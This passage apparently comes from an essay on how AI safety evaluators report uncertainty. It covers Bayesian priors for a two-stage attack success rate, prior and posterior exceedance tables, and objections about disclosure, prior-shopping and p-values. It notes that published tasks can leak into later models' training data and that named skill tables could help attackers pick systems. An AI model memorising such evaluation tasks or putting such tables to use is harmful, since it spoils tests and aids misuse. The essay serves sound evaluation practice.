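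| Probability that the rate exceeds 0.2 | 48% before the test, 31% after it |
| Rule fixed before the test | Add safeguards if the probability is above 10% |
| Decision | Add safeguards |
| Result with Jeffreys priors | Median 0.12 (0.01 to 0.42); probability above 0.2 is 26%; same decision |
| Correlation between stage rates | Zero, because the tests and the priors are separate; 4,000 joint draws attached |
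| Best-fit point | Stage rates 0.6 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.12; for checking the fit only |
| Limits outside the interval | One team tried one set of tools, so the true rates may be higher. Success at stage two may depend on how the system completed stage one |

With uniform priors on both stages, the prior probability that the overall rate exceeds x is 1 − x + x log x, where log is the natural logarithm. The next table compares it with the posterior probability:

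| Threshold | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 48% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 15% | under 1% |

The ten attempts nearly rule out a success rate above 0.5, but they leave the probability that it exceeds 0.1 unchanged at 67%. They make both very low and very high rates less plausible, and at a threshold of 0.1 the two effects happen to cancel. If the threshold had been 0.1, a reader who saw only the final 67% might have thought it came from the attempts, although the prior already gave the same probability.

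The specimen also shows that the first weakness to fix is at stage two, where the only evidence of ability is a single success. A few more attempts there would be more useful than a long argument about the priors, because changing the priors does not change the decision.

### Objections

Many readers want one number, and METR's experience suggests that journalists and executives will often ignore everything after it, even when an interval is available. This is a good reason to put the interval in the same sentence as the estimate and to choose the number carefully. When a threshold exists, the exceedance probability is the better choice because it already reflects the width of the posterior.

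A more serious objection is that publishing detailed results could be dangerous. A transcript of a successful attack may contain instructions, and published tasks can end up in the training data of later systems, which ruins the test. The Princeton researchers consider transcripts necessary for meaningful safety evaluation of AI agents, but transcripts of weapons tests should not be released to the public.

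Most of the statistical content is not sensitive. For example, "Task 17: 3 successes in 5 attempts" does not reveal how to do task 17. METR publishes its raw data but keeps many tasks private. The labels can still be sensitive, since an attacker could use a table of named weapons skills to choose a system for each step. Evaluators can publish the results under code names and give the key, the tasks and the transcripts to a government institute or another trusted reviewer. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a formal version with four levels of disclosure and a procedure for deciding disputed cases. In extreme cases even the counts may have to stay confidential, and then the public report should name who has checked them.

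A company could choose a prior that brings the exceedance probability just below its limit. The best protection is to register the prior, the threshold and the decision rule before the test. Publishing the counts also helps, because a critic with a different prior can then recalculate the result in minutes.

A dishonest analyst who avoided priors could still publish only the result they preferred. In the biology trial, people with AI did better at growing cells, with a p-value of 0.059 among everyone who took part and 0.025 among those who attended nearly all the sessions. The usual cut-off is 0.05, so whether the result counts as significant depends on which participants are included. Hong and colleagues had registered their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group, and they published both results.

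A figure such as 31% looks more exact than ten attempts can justify, so evaluators should round it and give the range across priors, such as "between a quarter and a third". Some uncertainties also can't be credibly quantified. For example, evaluators can't use the posterior to derive the probability that elicitation was weak, and it would be misleading to suggest that they can.

Reporting uncertainty only in words is still worse. "Somewhat unlikely" could mean 20% to one reader and 40% to another, and no one can combine it with a second judgement or check it against later events. In a small pilot by Navaie, nine out of ten safety papers had a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk, but in a separate audit of eight papers, scores for structured and quantified statements of uncertainty were close to zero. Evaluators who have only a judgement can give it as a rough range, such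 as 5% to 20%, and state that it comes from expert opinion and not from the test data.
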